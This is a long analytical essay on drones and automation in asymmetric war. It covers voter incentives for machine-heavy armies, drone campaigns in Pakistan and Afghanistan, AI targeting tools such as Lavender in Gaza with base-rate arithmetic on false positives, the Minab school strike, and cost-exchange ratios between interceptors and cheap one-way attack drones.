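Caverley (2010), in *The Myth of Military Myopia*, argues that voters have good reasons not to object to the waste if machines make small wars cheap but hard to win. An army can rely on soldiers or on equipment such as aircraft, tanks and shells. Soldiers come disproportionately from families of modest means, while the rich pay most of the taxes that buy equipment. In 2005 the richest fifth of Americans paid 69 percent of federal taxes and the middle fifth paid 9 percent. A voter in the middle therefore prefers to spend money rather than lives, even against insurgents, where equipment is a poor substitute for people. The usual estimate is that such wars need 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants.

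An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a voter values victory at 100. An army of soldiers would win 60 percent of the time but place a burden of 50 on that voter, for an expected gain of 10. An army of machines would win only 30 percent of the time but place a burden of 10 on the voter, for an expected gain of 20. The voter therefore prefers machines, even though they halve the chance of winning. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears most of the burden.

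Caverley's main evidence is from Vietnam. In a June 1965 poll, about 80 percent of Americans either doubted that air power alone could stop North Vietnamese infiltration or were unsure, but 58 percent wanted the bombing to continue. In August 1966 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, proposed assigning a significant number of battalions to protecting villages, a task historians often blame him for neglecting. Maxwell Taylor, an adviser to President Johnson, warned that the plan would raise American casualties, though it might end the war sooner, and Johnson made sure that Westmoreland did not think he had approval. In fiscal year 1969, about 5 percent of the $21.5 billion spent on the war went to pacification and civil operations.

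These documents are good evidence that civilian leaders, as well as generals, chose firepower. They do not show that firepower removes the pressure to withdraw, since more than 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam and the pressure became overwhelming. Drones bring the voter's share of the burden much closer to zero, so they should fit the theory better than the war Caverley studied. The record of democracies is at least consistent with the theory. They won 62 percent of larger wars between 1816 and 1990, but only 47 percent of their interventions against insurgents abroad in a longer period. In a later book, *Democratic Militarism*, Caverley calculates that democracies took part in 30 of the 69 new conflicts between 2000 and 2009, up from less than 15 percent of new interventions between 1960 and 1989. The number of democracies also rose, so cheap weapons cannot explain the whole increase.

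In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) give a different reason why unmanned weapons appeal to democracies. Elected governments want to limit military spending, avoid casualties among their own troops and obey the laws of war. Ordinary weapons force them to choose among these aims. Cruise missiles, for instance, protect the troops, but their heavy warheads endanger civilians. A drone appears to satisfy all three aims because it costs less than a piloted aircraft, puts no pilot in danger and can circle for hours until civilians have moved away.

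The German political scientists Sauer and Schörnig warn that sending machines instead of soldiers looks like an easy solution but may backfire. A single Predator or Reaper drone needed as many as 170 people to operate it and process its images, so the savings were smaller than they seemed. Rivals could copy the technology. Governments would also support missions they would otherwise have rejected, and Sauer and Schörnig cite the 2011 intervention in Libya as an example. The Obama administration argued that it did not need authorisation from Congress, partly because the operation involved no ground troops and so put no American forces at risk.

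Sauer and Schörnig's claim that drones especially attract democracies has held up less well. In 2011, 24 of the 34 countries with medium or heavy drones were democracies, but so were most rich countries, as they recognised. Russia and Iran have since become two of the heaviest users of drones in war. Governments of every kind want cheap firepower, though elected ones may be the most eager to avoid casualties.

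### Do people support force more when no soldiers are at risk?

Experiments suggest that sending machines reduces the pressure to give up, but not by much. For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about a fictional conflict in which the United States would attack with drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. The attack's purpose was to fight terrorists, stop a humanitarian disaster, restrain an aggressive state or help an ally against a threat at home. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so they could attribute differences in average support to the wording.

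Drones raised support for all four purposes. The increase was fairly small, about the size of the gap in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that it would seldom turn a majority against war into a majority in favour. People were also more willing to fight for aims they considered important, especially counterterrorism.

Even that modest effect may be exaggerated. People who read that a leader has chosen drones may infer other things about the conflict, such as unusual danger to ground troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three more experiments in which participants believed that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. In those experiments, support was no higher for drones than for ground troops. In surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, respondents preferred drone strikes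 to traditional operations, but telling them about the reduced risk to service members made no significant difference.

These studies bear more directly on starting a war than on giving one up. Participants judged a short description of an attack, whereas Mack's argument concerns a public that has watched a war go badly for years. Caverley cites research that found the expectation of success to be the most important influence on Americans' support for a war, so a drone campaign that drags on without visible progress should lose support. But it produces no funerals at home and few headlines, so voters may never think about it long enough to object. Machines may therefore protect a government more by reducing attention to a war than by increasing approval of it. A survey that describes the war to its participants cannot detect this effect.

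### Pakistan and Afghanistan

The United States came close to fighting a war without soldiers in Pakistan's tribal areas, where it carried out more than 400 drone strikes between 2004 and 2018. The campaign cost little enough to continue under three presidents, and for years the government did not officially acknowledge it.

The effect of killing leaders with drones depends on the enemy. The strikes killed many of al-Qaeda's senior members, and the group never carried out another attack on the scale of 2001. They also killed two successive leaders of the Pakistani Taliban, a movement fighting Pakistan's government, and in 2016 Akhtar Mansour, who led the separate Afghan Taliban. The Afghan Taliban named a new leader within days and took Kabul five years later. A small network with specialised members probably suffers more from such losses than a large movement that can replace its commanders.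 Drones were also not the only thing that weakened militants in Pakistan, because the Pakistani army launched a major ground offensive there in 2014.

Sauer and Schörnig cite an argument by two former soldiers, David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum, that public anger over the strikes was strengthening the extremists. Estimates of civilian deaths differed enormously. In Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal restricted drone strikes to reduce civilian casualties, but his successor, David Petraeus, largely reversed the restrictions.

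The United States never fought in Afghanistan with machines alone, and had about 100,000 troops there at the peak, but it came closer after 2014. Afghan soldiers did most of the fighting on the ground, American aircraft and drones supported them, and fewer than 20 Americans a year died in action between 2015 and 2020. The United States stayed for more than six years on those terms, then left. The war still cost tens of billions of dollars a year, and two presidents from different parties had decided that more time would not win it. Both pressures are part of Mack's chain, and neither depends on soldiers dying. The risk to soldiers still mattered, though, as President Joe Biden argued that the Taliban would start attacking American troops again if they stayed past the agreed date.

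### Imposing costs elsewhere

Pakistani militants responded much as Gartzke's theory predicts. In December 2009 a suicide bomber killed seven Americans working for the CIA, which ran the drone campaign, at a base in Khost, across the border in Afghanistan. The following May Faisal Shahzad, whom the Pakistani Taliban had trained, left a car bomb in Times Square in New York that failed to explode. He later told a court that drone strikes were among his reasons. The United States did not relent after either attack, and it carried out more strikes in Pakistan in 2010 than in any other year. Clinton had left Somalia after 18 deaths because few Americans thought the mission was worth more lives, but they cared a great deal about stopping al-Qaeda.

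Allies and supply lines are also vulnerable. Remotely piloted aircraft still need runways, and the countries that provide them can face pressure from their own voters and armies. After American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011, Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan for seven months and made the United States leave an airbase it had used for drones.

Shipping and energy may be better targets than people. The Houthis have attacked ships in the Red Sea, and Iran used its position on the Strait of Hormuz against the United States in 2026. Such attacks harm many people slightly, so they are less likely than a massacre to unite the public behind the war. They also undo the arrangement that Caverley describes, because voters who pay little for the drones still pay more for fuel, and expensive fuel hurts households with modest incomes more than rich ones. Gartzke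 gives this pressure too little weight, since he doubts that material losses can settle a serious dispute without human ones. Material losses may not make a government surrender something vital, but the weaker side often needs only to make a war of choice more trouble than it is worth.

### Riskless war and resolve

The legal philosopher Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that a state can protect its soldiers so well that it loses the moral justification for what they do. In war, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have personally done nothing wrong, and Kahn thought this permission depends on each side putting the other at risk. If only one side is in danger, the other is doing something closer to police work. It should follow stricter rules about whom it may kill, and different institutions should control the decision to use force. Kahn also predicted, in a passage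 Sauer and Schörnig quote, that America's military superiority would "create the conditions for increasing use of terrorism".

The moral argument is open to challenge. Artillery crews and submariners have often killed people who could not hit back, and the laws of war do not require equal danger. The objection has also done little to restrain governments, as the length of the Pakistan campaign shows. But the public does not judge drone strikes by results alone. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) reports a survey experiment in which neither the way a country used strikes nor the limits it placed on them was enough to explain whether people found them legitimate. A government that loosens its rules because its own soldiers are safe may therefore damage its reputation.

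An opponent may also conclude that a government unwilling to risk lives does not care much about winning, a possibility Gartzke takes seriously. Choosing machines suggests that the government is sensitive to casualties, and perhaps that it joined the war only because it expected few losses. The opponent then has reason to hold out, hoping that a modest loss will make the government quit.

This argument is sound for wars of choice, but it does not apply to every army that uses machines. Ukraine sends robots into trenches because it is short of infantry in a war for its survival. Even in a war of choice, weak resolve may be enough if continuing requires almost no sacrifice. Drones therefore do more to keep the stronger side fighting than to persuade the weaker side to quit. Guerrillas who rely on exhausting their enemy may have to wait much longer. After 2014, the Taliban needed nearly seven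 more years, and lost many thousands of fighters, to outlast an opponent that was losing fewer than 20 soldiers a year in combat.

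## Can AI find fighters who hide among civilians?

Guerrillas can wait out an army of machines only as long as it cannot find them. Lyall and Wilson argued that vehicles cut soldiers off from the people who knew who the insurgents were, and drones cut them off further. But armies now have information that no occupier had in the 1950s. Most adults carry a phone that reveals roughly where they are and whom they call. Cameras can match a face at a checkpoint to a name, and AI decision-support systems can search all these records together. So far, such systems seem good at tracking people an army already knows about but much less reliable at identifying other fighters.

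### Detecting, identifying and judging a person

To strike the right person, an army has to detect someone, identify them, and judge whether they are a fighter or about to attack. Under the laws of war, it may attack members of an organised armed group, but it may attack other people only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Detection has improved the most. A drone can watch a street for hours, though it cannot see into a tunnel. Identification is harder because the army often tracks a phone and has to assume its owner is holding it. Human Rights Watch (2024) warns that people in war zones often change phones or numbers, and that phone location data is too imprecise to place a particular person in a particular building. Face recognition does not depend on who is holding a phone, but it also makes mistakes. In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Israeli soldiers had pulled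 the poet Mosab Abu Toha out of a crowd fleeing northern Gaza after software matched him to a list of wanted people. They released him two days later.

Watching someone closely does not reveal what he intends to do. In August 2021 American drone operators followed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker in Kabul, for about eight hours. They mistook the containers he loaded into his car for explosives and launched a strike that killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The intentions of organisations can also be misread. Before October 2023 Gaza was one of the most closely watched places in the world, and Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year before the attack, but officials thought Hamas was incapable of carrying it out.

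### Why accurate software can still flag mostly civilians

Most people in a war zone are not fighters, so even a low error rate can produce a long list of innocent people. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10,000 fighters live in a population of 1,000,000. Software scores everyone, and it correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilians. It flags 9,000 fighters. But there are 990,000 civilians, and 2 percent of them is 19,800 people. The list therefore contains 28,800 names, and only 31 percent of them are fighters. The general formula is:

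Fighters' share of the list = (fighters × detection rate) ÷ (fighters × detection rate + civilians × false-alarm rate)

Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Software flags 99% of fighters | 9,900 | 19,800 | 33% |
| Software flags 0.2% of civilians | 9,000 | 1,980 | 82% |
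| Software flags 5% of civilians | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 50,000 of the million are fighters | 45,000 | 19,000 | 70% |
| 1,000 of the million are fighters | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |

Reducing false alarms improves the list far more than finding a larger share of the fighters, which barely helps. The method works worst against small underground movements because almost everyone it could flag is a civilian.

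A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, it would leave 8,100 fighters and 396 civilians, so 95 percent of the names would be correct. But a fighter's brother may share his address, call the same people and borrow his phone. A second program using the same data would probably flag the brother again, whereas a neighbour who knew the family would not. This is one reason informants are hard to replace.

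### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza has been the largest test of these methods. According to Human Rights Watch's reconstruction, the Lavender software learns from data on people whom the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group, then looks for similar people in the wider population. It gives almost every resident a score from 1 to 100, and officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings, rather than people, as targets. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerts officers when a marked person's phone arrives at a particular place, often the family home.

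A book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, describes clues that software might use to identify fighters, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses. Changing phones or addresses is much weaker evidence in a war that has driven most people from their homes. A model trained on peacetime behaviour could therefore become less accurate just as the army begins to rely on it.

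The most detailed account of Lavender in use comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

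If 90 percent of Lavender's names were right, it would be far better than the software in the example and would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people in a population of 2.3 million, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 civilians. But the true accuracy was probably lower. Officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and a sample taken at one threshold is a poor guide to the accuracy of a list made at a lower one. Checking that a target was male could not catch a man marked by mistake. In the example, removing all the women would raise the fighters' share of the list only from 31 to 48 percent, assuming that half the wrongly flagged civilians were women.

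The definition of a Hamas operative also affects how accurate the list looks. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Israeli estimates of Hamas's size in 2026 differ widely depending on who is counted. The Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 put its armed strength at 25,000 to 30,000, according to The Yeshiva World's *HAMAS REARMING*. A later Yeshiva World report, *HAMAS REBUILDING*, gives an Israeli assessment of about 80,000 personnel, including those who run the government. Software trained on the wider group might correctly identify thousands of its members whom the army had no right to attack.

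The army rejects much of this account. The IDF, Israel's military, told *The Guardian* that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify each target. But in a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200 described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, and said the unit had used it in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a closely related tool. The army had also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Its denial that such software exists is therefore weak, but outsiders cannot easily check how carefully analysts reviewed each name. The officers' accounts agree with one another, though none could speak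 publicly.

### What Israel gained in Gaza

The army's rules for strikes probably affected the number of civilian deaths more than the accuracy of its lists did. Officers told +972 Magazine that the army preferred to bomb junior fighters at home, because homes were easier to link to names, and that in the first weeks it permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one. One officer gave the example of a house with a single operative and ten other people. If strikes killed everyone in such houses, fighters would make up about 8 percent of the dead if nine out of ten names on the list were right, and about 9 percent if every name were right. American rules for the war against Islamic State were much stricter. General Peter Gersten, who helped to run that campaign, said that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

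The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when it expects excessive civilian harm. But its own intelligence records suggest that a very high proportion of the dead were civilians. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a classified list of 47,653 people whom the army considered active members of Hamas's or Islamic Jihad's armed wings. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, including 1,570 who were only probably dead. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths, so identified fighters made up 17 percent of the total.

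The 83 percent figure is an estimate, because the database omits fighters whom the army could not name and people who fought without joining either group, while the Health Ministry's count probably misses many deaths. The army did not dispute the numbers at first, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why. Even if the army had killed twice as many fighters as it recorded, about two-thirds of the dead would have been civilians. The civilian share may have risen later in the war. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports an estimate based on data collected after Israel resumed its offensive in March 2025.

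According to intelligence sources, the names in the database came from documents that the army had captured from the groups. Armies have long used captured membership records, and troops usually have to enter enemy territory to seize them. After 19 months of war, Israel had killed fewer than one in five of the people listed, even with their names and its surveillance systems. American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 members in the meantime. Many of the recruits presumably had no record as militants, so they would be harder to recognise from past behaviour.

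Israel has been much better at finding Hamas's leaders. On 6 December 2026 it killed Nafez Sbeih, the head of the group's armed wing, in a strike on Gaza City. Reuters' *Israeli military kills chief of Hamas' armed wing in Gaza strike* (2026) cites residents and medics who counted six dead, including two children. Sbeih had held the job only since May, and Al-Monitor's *Israel kills Hamas military chief in Gaza* (2026) reports that he was the fifth person in it to die since the war began. Israel and Hamas had agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025, but Israel vowed to keep striking the group.

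Hamas has survived these losses, though in a much weaker state. Crissy and Halabi's *Hamas survived Israel's military assault* (2026) found in August that it was still recruiting, paying salaries, collecting taxes and taking part in talks about Gaza's future. Israeli officials disagree about how far it has recovered. The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas unable to rebuild weapons arsenal, preparing attacks on IDF* cites an official who described internal unrest and a shortage of weapons. Eichner and Ben Kimon's *What's behind Hamas's threat, and can it strike Israel?* (2026) reports that Hamas was stockpiling weapons and rebuilding tunnels in October, but could not repeat its October 2023 attack on the same scale. Israel has not destroyed Hamas, as its leaders had promised it would.

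Gaza is an unusual test. It is small and fenced in, and Israel had collected data on its residents for years, so surveillance should work better there than in a large, mountainous country. But few insurgents have tunnels as extensive as Hamas's. Israel also fought with large numbers of ground troops and destroyed much of the territory, so the software's effect is hard to isolate.

### Evidence from Pakistan and other countries

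Surveillance seems to have worked better in Pakistan's tribal areas. The political scientist Asfandyar Mir, in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018), attributes the success of American drones there to legibility, meaning how well a state knows the population its enemies live among, and to speed in acting on information. Mir argues that the United States lacked both until about 2008. It then greatly expanded its surveillance and received more help from Pakistan, and the militants lost much of their freedom to move, train and communicate.

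*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore, 2019) links the US drone programme in Pakistan to a fall in insurgent violence. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month in the affected area, which had experienced about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before. The strikes did too little damage to explain the whole reduction. Militants who feared the drones also avoided phones and travel and grew suspicious of one another. Surveillance can therefore weaken a group without finding most of its members, if they believe it might find them.

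The exact size of the effect is uncertain because other things were changing in Pakistan at the same time, including the army's own operations. The programme also had help from Pakistani officials and local informants, who knew things about families and villages that a camera could not detect. This fits Lyall and Wilson's argument better than the idea that machines can replace such knowledge.

Earlier research concentrated on the American drone campaign in Pakistan. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022) compared terrorism in the 18 countries that had armed drones with terrorism elsewhere between 2001 and 2019, and found that having an armed drone programme was associated with significantly less terrorism. But countries that buy drones may also improve their intelligence services and police, and statistical controls can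 account for only part of this. A fall in terrorist attacks also doesn't mean that an insurgency has been defeated. The Taliban took Kabul after the United States had used drones in Afghanistan for two decades. Israel, one of the most experienced users of armed drones, suffered the deadliest attack in its history four years after the study period ended.

### The school in Minab

A targeting system can fail even when nobody has to pick a fighter out of a crowd. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and later reports estimate that about 120 of the dead were children. US officials quoted in the *New York Times* said investigators had found the United States responsible (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

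The building stood on the site of a military base but had housed a school for several years. The school had a website, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to question the target unless they compared new images with old ones. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the relevant computer systems did not share information.

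It is less clear whether AI contributed. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the Maven Smart System had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude was apparently not decisive in choosing the school. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) adds over-reliance on AI to the causes that officials have given the press, alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in September. Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

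The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It delayed a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The available evidence suggests that the main cause was an outdated record that people failed to correct, but the software is still relevant. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners prepare many such targets long before a war, so the officers may not have had to rush this one, but a large target list leaves less time to recheck each entry. If one target in every 1,000 rested on a similar mistake, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would include 13 of them. Better software could also have prevented the strike by comparing satellite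 images automatically or by showing the analyst's note to whoever approved the target. Armies can use automation to check targets more carefully, but in both Gaza and Iran they used much of it to strike more often.

### Does automation make it cheaper to punish everyone?

In Arreguín-Toft's theory, barbarism is the one strategy that usually beats guerrillas. It has often taken many soldiers to clear villages, guard camps and find the people to punish. Automation can reduce the number of people involved and make them less reluctant to take part. One of Lavender's users, who had lost people in the October 2023 attack, told +972 Magazine, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen.

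Some strikes in Gaza were openly meant to affect civilians' behaviour, according to intelligence analysts quoted in the press. The Gospel's lists included "power targets", such as high-rise buildings, whose destruction was supposed to shock people into pressuring Hamas. Longreads (2023) relays a former officer's description of the system as a "mass assassination factory". This kind of bombing is older than the software, but the software can supply targets faster than analysts working by hand.

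Surveillance also lets an occupier control people without killing them. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes Red Wolf, a face recognition system at Israeli checkpoints in the West Bank city of Hebron. It compares each Palestinian's face with a database, and soldiers can turn away anyone it does not recognise. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that soldiers used a phone app called Blue Wolf to photograph Palestinians, and that units competed to collect the most pictures. Such systems let a few soldiers do what once required officers who knew the neighbourhood. Human Rights Watch warns that the Israeli army's wide definition of terrorism, which has covered Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank, could carry over into software that selects targets.

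Kalyvas's argument about selective violence suggests a limit to what an occupier can achieve this way. A civilian who cannot see his score, or learn that a borrowed phone raised it, does not know how to stay safe. Violence that the army regards as selective may therefore seem random to the people living under it. A senior officer who had used Lavender expected Hamas to find recruits more easily because so many families had lost relatives.

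Several things have restrained the use of these systems, though none reliably. The army slowed its bombing of junior fighters in their homes partly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon and partly because of American pressure. The destruction also made the software less useful, since people who had fled their homes were harder to link to an address. The laws of war require commanders to weigh civilian harm, but officers can meet that requirement on paper by applying a fixed limit to thousands of cases. Some operators objected and spoke to journalists, which would be less likely if the system needed fewer operators.

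Whether Israel's conduct fits Arreguín-Toft's definition of barbarism is disputed. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, and Israel rejected the finding. If the label applies, the campaign has so far achieved less than his theory predicts. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, reported that Israel had taken control of more than three-quarters of Gaza, yet Hamas continued to fight as a guerrilla force and govern some areas. An even more destructive campaign might have broken Hamas. Automation could have reduced the number of soldiers needed, but it would not have removed the foreign pressure or settled who would govern afterwards.

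### Who still benefits from hiding

Hiding among civilians now protects an organisation better than it protects its leaders. Over months in charge, a commander has to communicate and meet people, and each contact gives an enemy with constant surveillance another chance to find him. An ordinary fighter with no record is hard to distinguish from his neighbours once he puts away his weapon. Small clandestine groups are also hard to find, because searching for a few people among many civilians produces many false alarms. This advantage ends once the enemy learns their names, and small groups have fewer people to replace those they lose.

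Fighters also have to give up more to stay hidden. The militants Mir and Moore studied protected themselves by avoiding phones and travel, and carried out fewer attacks as a result. Mao and Giap saw guerrilla warfare as a stage in which a movement gathers strength for larger battles. A group that cannot assemble or train without attracting drones may never reach the next stage, even if it can keep its enemy from winning.

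Harm to civilians has also increased. They have always suffered when armies could not tell them from guerrillas, but their phones, relatives and addresses can now mark them as targets before any soldier has seen them. Fighters who move among them may be betting that civilian deaths will turn opinion against the stronger side, as happened to the French in Algeria. Israel endured two years of severe criticism before it accepted a ceasefire. Hamas survived, but tens of thousands of other people died.

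## Do cheap drones make war too expensive for the stronger side?

Some of the stronger side's weapons are now too expensive to use against cheap drones, but drones have not made war unaffordable for a rich country. A weaker state cannot hide its factories the way Hamas's fighters hide among civilians, but it can launch cheap attacks that are expensive to defend against. In Mack's terms, this adds to the burden of the war at home for the stronger side, even if it shoots down nearly every drone.

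Most of this argument is based on the Shahed-136, a long-range Iranian drone that destroys itself on its target (a "one-way attack drone"). According to *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026), it weighs about 200 kilograms, carries a warhead of 40 to 90 kilograms and has a range of 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres. It flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, which is slow for an aircraft. Russia builds its own version, the Geran.

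### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to make it. For drones, the formula is:

Cost-exchange ratio = (price of one interceptor × interceptors fired per drone) ÷ price of one drone

A ratio above 1 means the defender pays more than the attacker. Scharre prices three American interceptors at about $4 million for a Patriot missile, $125,000 for a Coyote and $15,000 for a Merops, a small drone that chases other drones. He puts the Shahed at $35,000, or $7,000 on some recent estimates. Ukraine makes interceptor drones for about $1,000 each, according to Livingstone (2026), *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*.

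| Interceptor | One fired at a $35,000 drone | One fired at a $7,000 drone | Two fired at a $35,000 drone | Two fired at a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, $4 million | 114:1 | 571:1 | 229:1 | 1,143:1 |
| Coyote, $125,000 | 3.6:1 | 18:1 | 7.1:1 | 36:1 |
| Merops, $15,000 | 0.43:1 | 2.1:1 | 0.86:1 | 4.3:1 |
| Ukrainian drone, $1,000 | 0.03:1 | 0.14:1 | 0.06:1 | 0.29:1 |

The choice of interceptor affects the ratio of interceptor price to drone price far more than the disputed price of the Shahed does. Switching from Patriot to Merops cuts the ratio by a factor of about 270, while the two prices given for the Shahed differ by a factor of five.

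Defenders often fire two interceptors at a drone because one may miss. If each has an 80 percent chance of success and their failures are unrelated, one lets through 20 percent of drones and two let through 4 percent. Cheap interceptors probably miss more often, which the table doesn't account for. If a Merops succeeded only half the time, the defender would need to fire five at each drone, at a cost of $75,000, to do as well and let through about 3 percent. That is about twice the price of a $35,000 Shahed but still a small fraction of the price of a Patriot interceptor.

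### Where the prices come from

Budget figures support the Patriot price well. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Seeks 2,798 Patriot PAC-3 MSE Interceptors* reports that the US Army has asked for $12.2 billion to buy 2,798 of the newest Patriot missiles, or about $4.4 million each. The Pentagon's 2026 budget works out to about $4.6 million each, though such totals may cover more than the missiles themselves.

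The price of a Shahed is much less certain. The $35,000 figure comes from CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, which estimated the cost of Russia's version, not Iran's. It took the midpoint between a low estimate of $20,000 and the more common $50,000, and called the result conservatively high.

*Drones Like Bicycles* (Phenomenal World, 2026) infers the $7,000 figure for a Shahed from the cost of making tractors. A basic 75-horsepower tractor costs about $7,000 to make in Iran and about $35,000 in the United States. LUCAS, an American drone modelled on the Shahed, also costs $35,000 to make, so the same one-to-five ratio gives $7,000 for a Shahed. An academic in Tehran supplied a lower figure of about $4,000, which the article could not verify.

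This method is clever but rough. Tractors and drones use different parts, and sanctions probably raise the price of imported electronics more than the price of steel. LUCAS is also the more advanced drone, which suggests a Shahed could cost even less. The comparison is a better guide to effort than to price. Making a Shahed takes Iran about as much labour and material as making a tractor, and one Iranian company makes 35,000 tractors a year.

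### Who can afford the exchange?

Whether a cost-exchange ratio of 114:1 is ruinous depends on how much money each side has. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, estimates that in 2025 the United States spent $954 billion on its military and Iran spent $7.4 billion, a ratio of 129:1. If one Patriot stops each $35,000 drone, the exchange therefore uses up a slightly smaller share of the American military budget than of the Iranian one. The defender's relative burden is the cost-exchange ratio divided by the ratio of the two budgets. At a value of 1, both sides give up the same share of their military spending.

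| Defender and attacker | Defender's budget ÷ attacker's budget | Burden with one Patriot per $35,000 drone | Burden with one Merops per $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States against Iran | 129 | 0.9 | 0.003 |
| Saudi Arabia against Iran | 11 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Ukraine against Russia | 0.44 | 258 | 1 |

The American result depends heavily on its assumptions. Firing two Patriots per drone doubles the burden from 0.9 to 1.8. Halving the American budget to allow for commitments elsewhere, as Arreguín-Toft did when he measured power, has the same effect. Using the $7,000 drone price instead raises the burden to 4.4. But SIPRI converts budgets at market exchange rates, so a weak Iranian currency makes Iran's drones look cheap and its budget look small.

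The other two rows matter more. Saudi Arabia is far richer than Iran, yet it could not defend itself this way for long. In Ukraine, the stronger side, Russia, is sending drones by the thousand. Cheap drones give an advantage to whoever attacks with them, and the poorer side suffers most when it has to defend. This is probably why Ukraine developed cheap interceptors before much richer countries did.

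### Stockpiles and factories

Iran launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles in 39 days of war, according to Scharre's article in Foreign Affairs. Stopping each drone with one Patriot interceptor would have cost $17.6 billion, less than 2 percent of a year's American military spending. The United States could have afforded that, but it could not have obtained enough interceptors. In 2025, Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 PAC-3s, the interceptors that Patriot batteries fire, according to The News International's *Iran's drones cost a fraction of US weapons shooting them down*. At that rate, 4,400 would take about seven years to deliver.

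Drones are much quicker to build than interceptors. Russia's factory at Alabuga reportedly makes between 18,540 and 24,460 Shahed-type drones a year, at least 30 times the 2025 output of PAC-3 interceptors. The Pentagon wants to buy 3,203 PAC-3 MSE missiles in the 2027 fiscal year, up from 357 in 2026, but Shephard Media's *Pentagon's 800% PAC-3 MSE surge faces production bottleneck as Patriot demand soars* predicts that manufacturing limits will hinder the increase.

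Running short of interceptors is more dangerous for the defender than overspending on them, because a Patriot fired at a drone cannot be used later against a ballistic missile, which a small interceptor drone cannot stop. An attacker can therefore gain from a drone that does no damage if the defender uses a scarce missile to stop it. The war on Iran depleted American interceptor stocks, and any country that might fight the United States next can take that into account.

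### What the interceptor protects

The ratio also leaves out the target. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* argues that commanders should compare the price of an interceptor with the value of what it saves. An interceptor is worth firing, money apart from scarcity, when:

Price of interceptor < chance that the drone would hit × chance that the interceptor stops it × damage the hit would do

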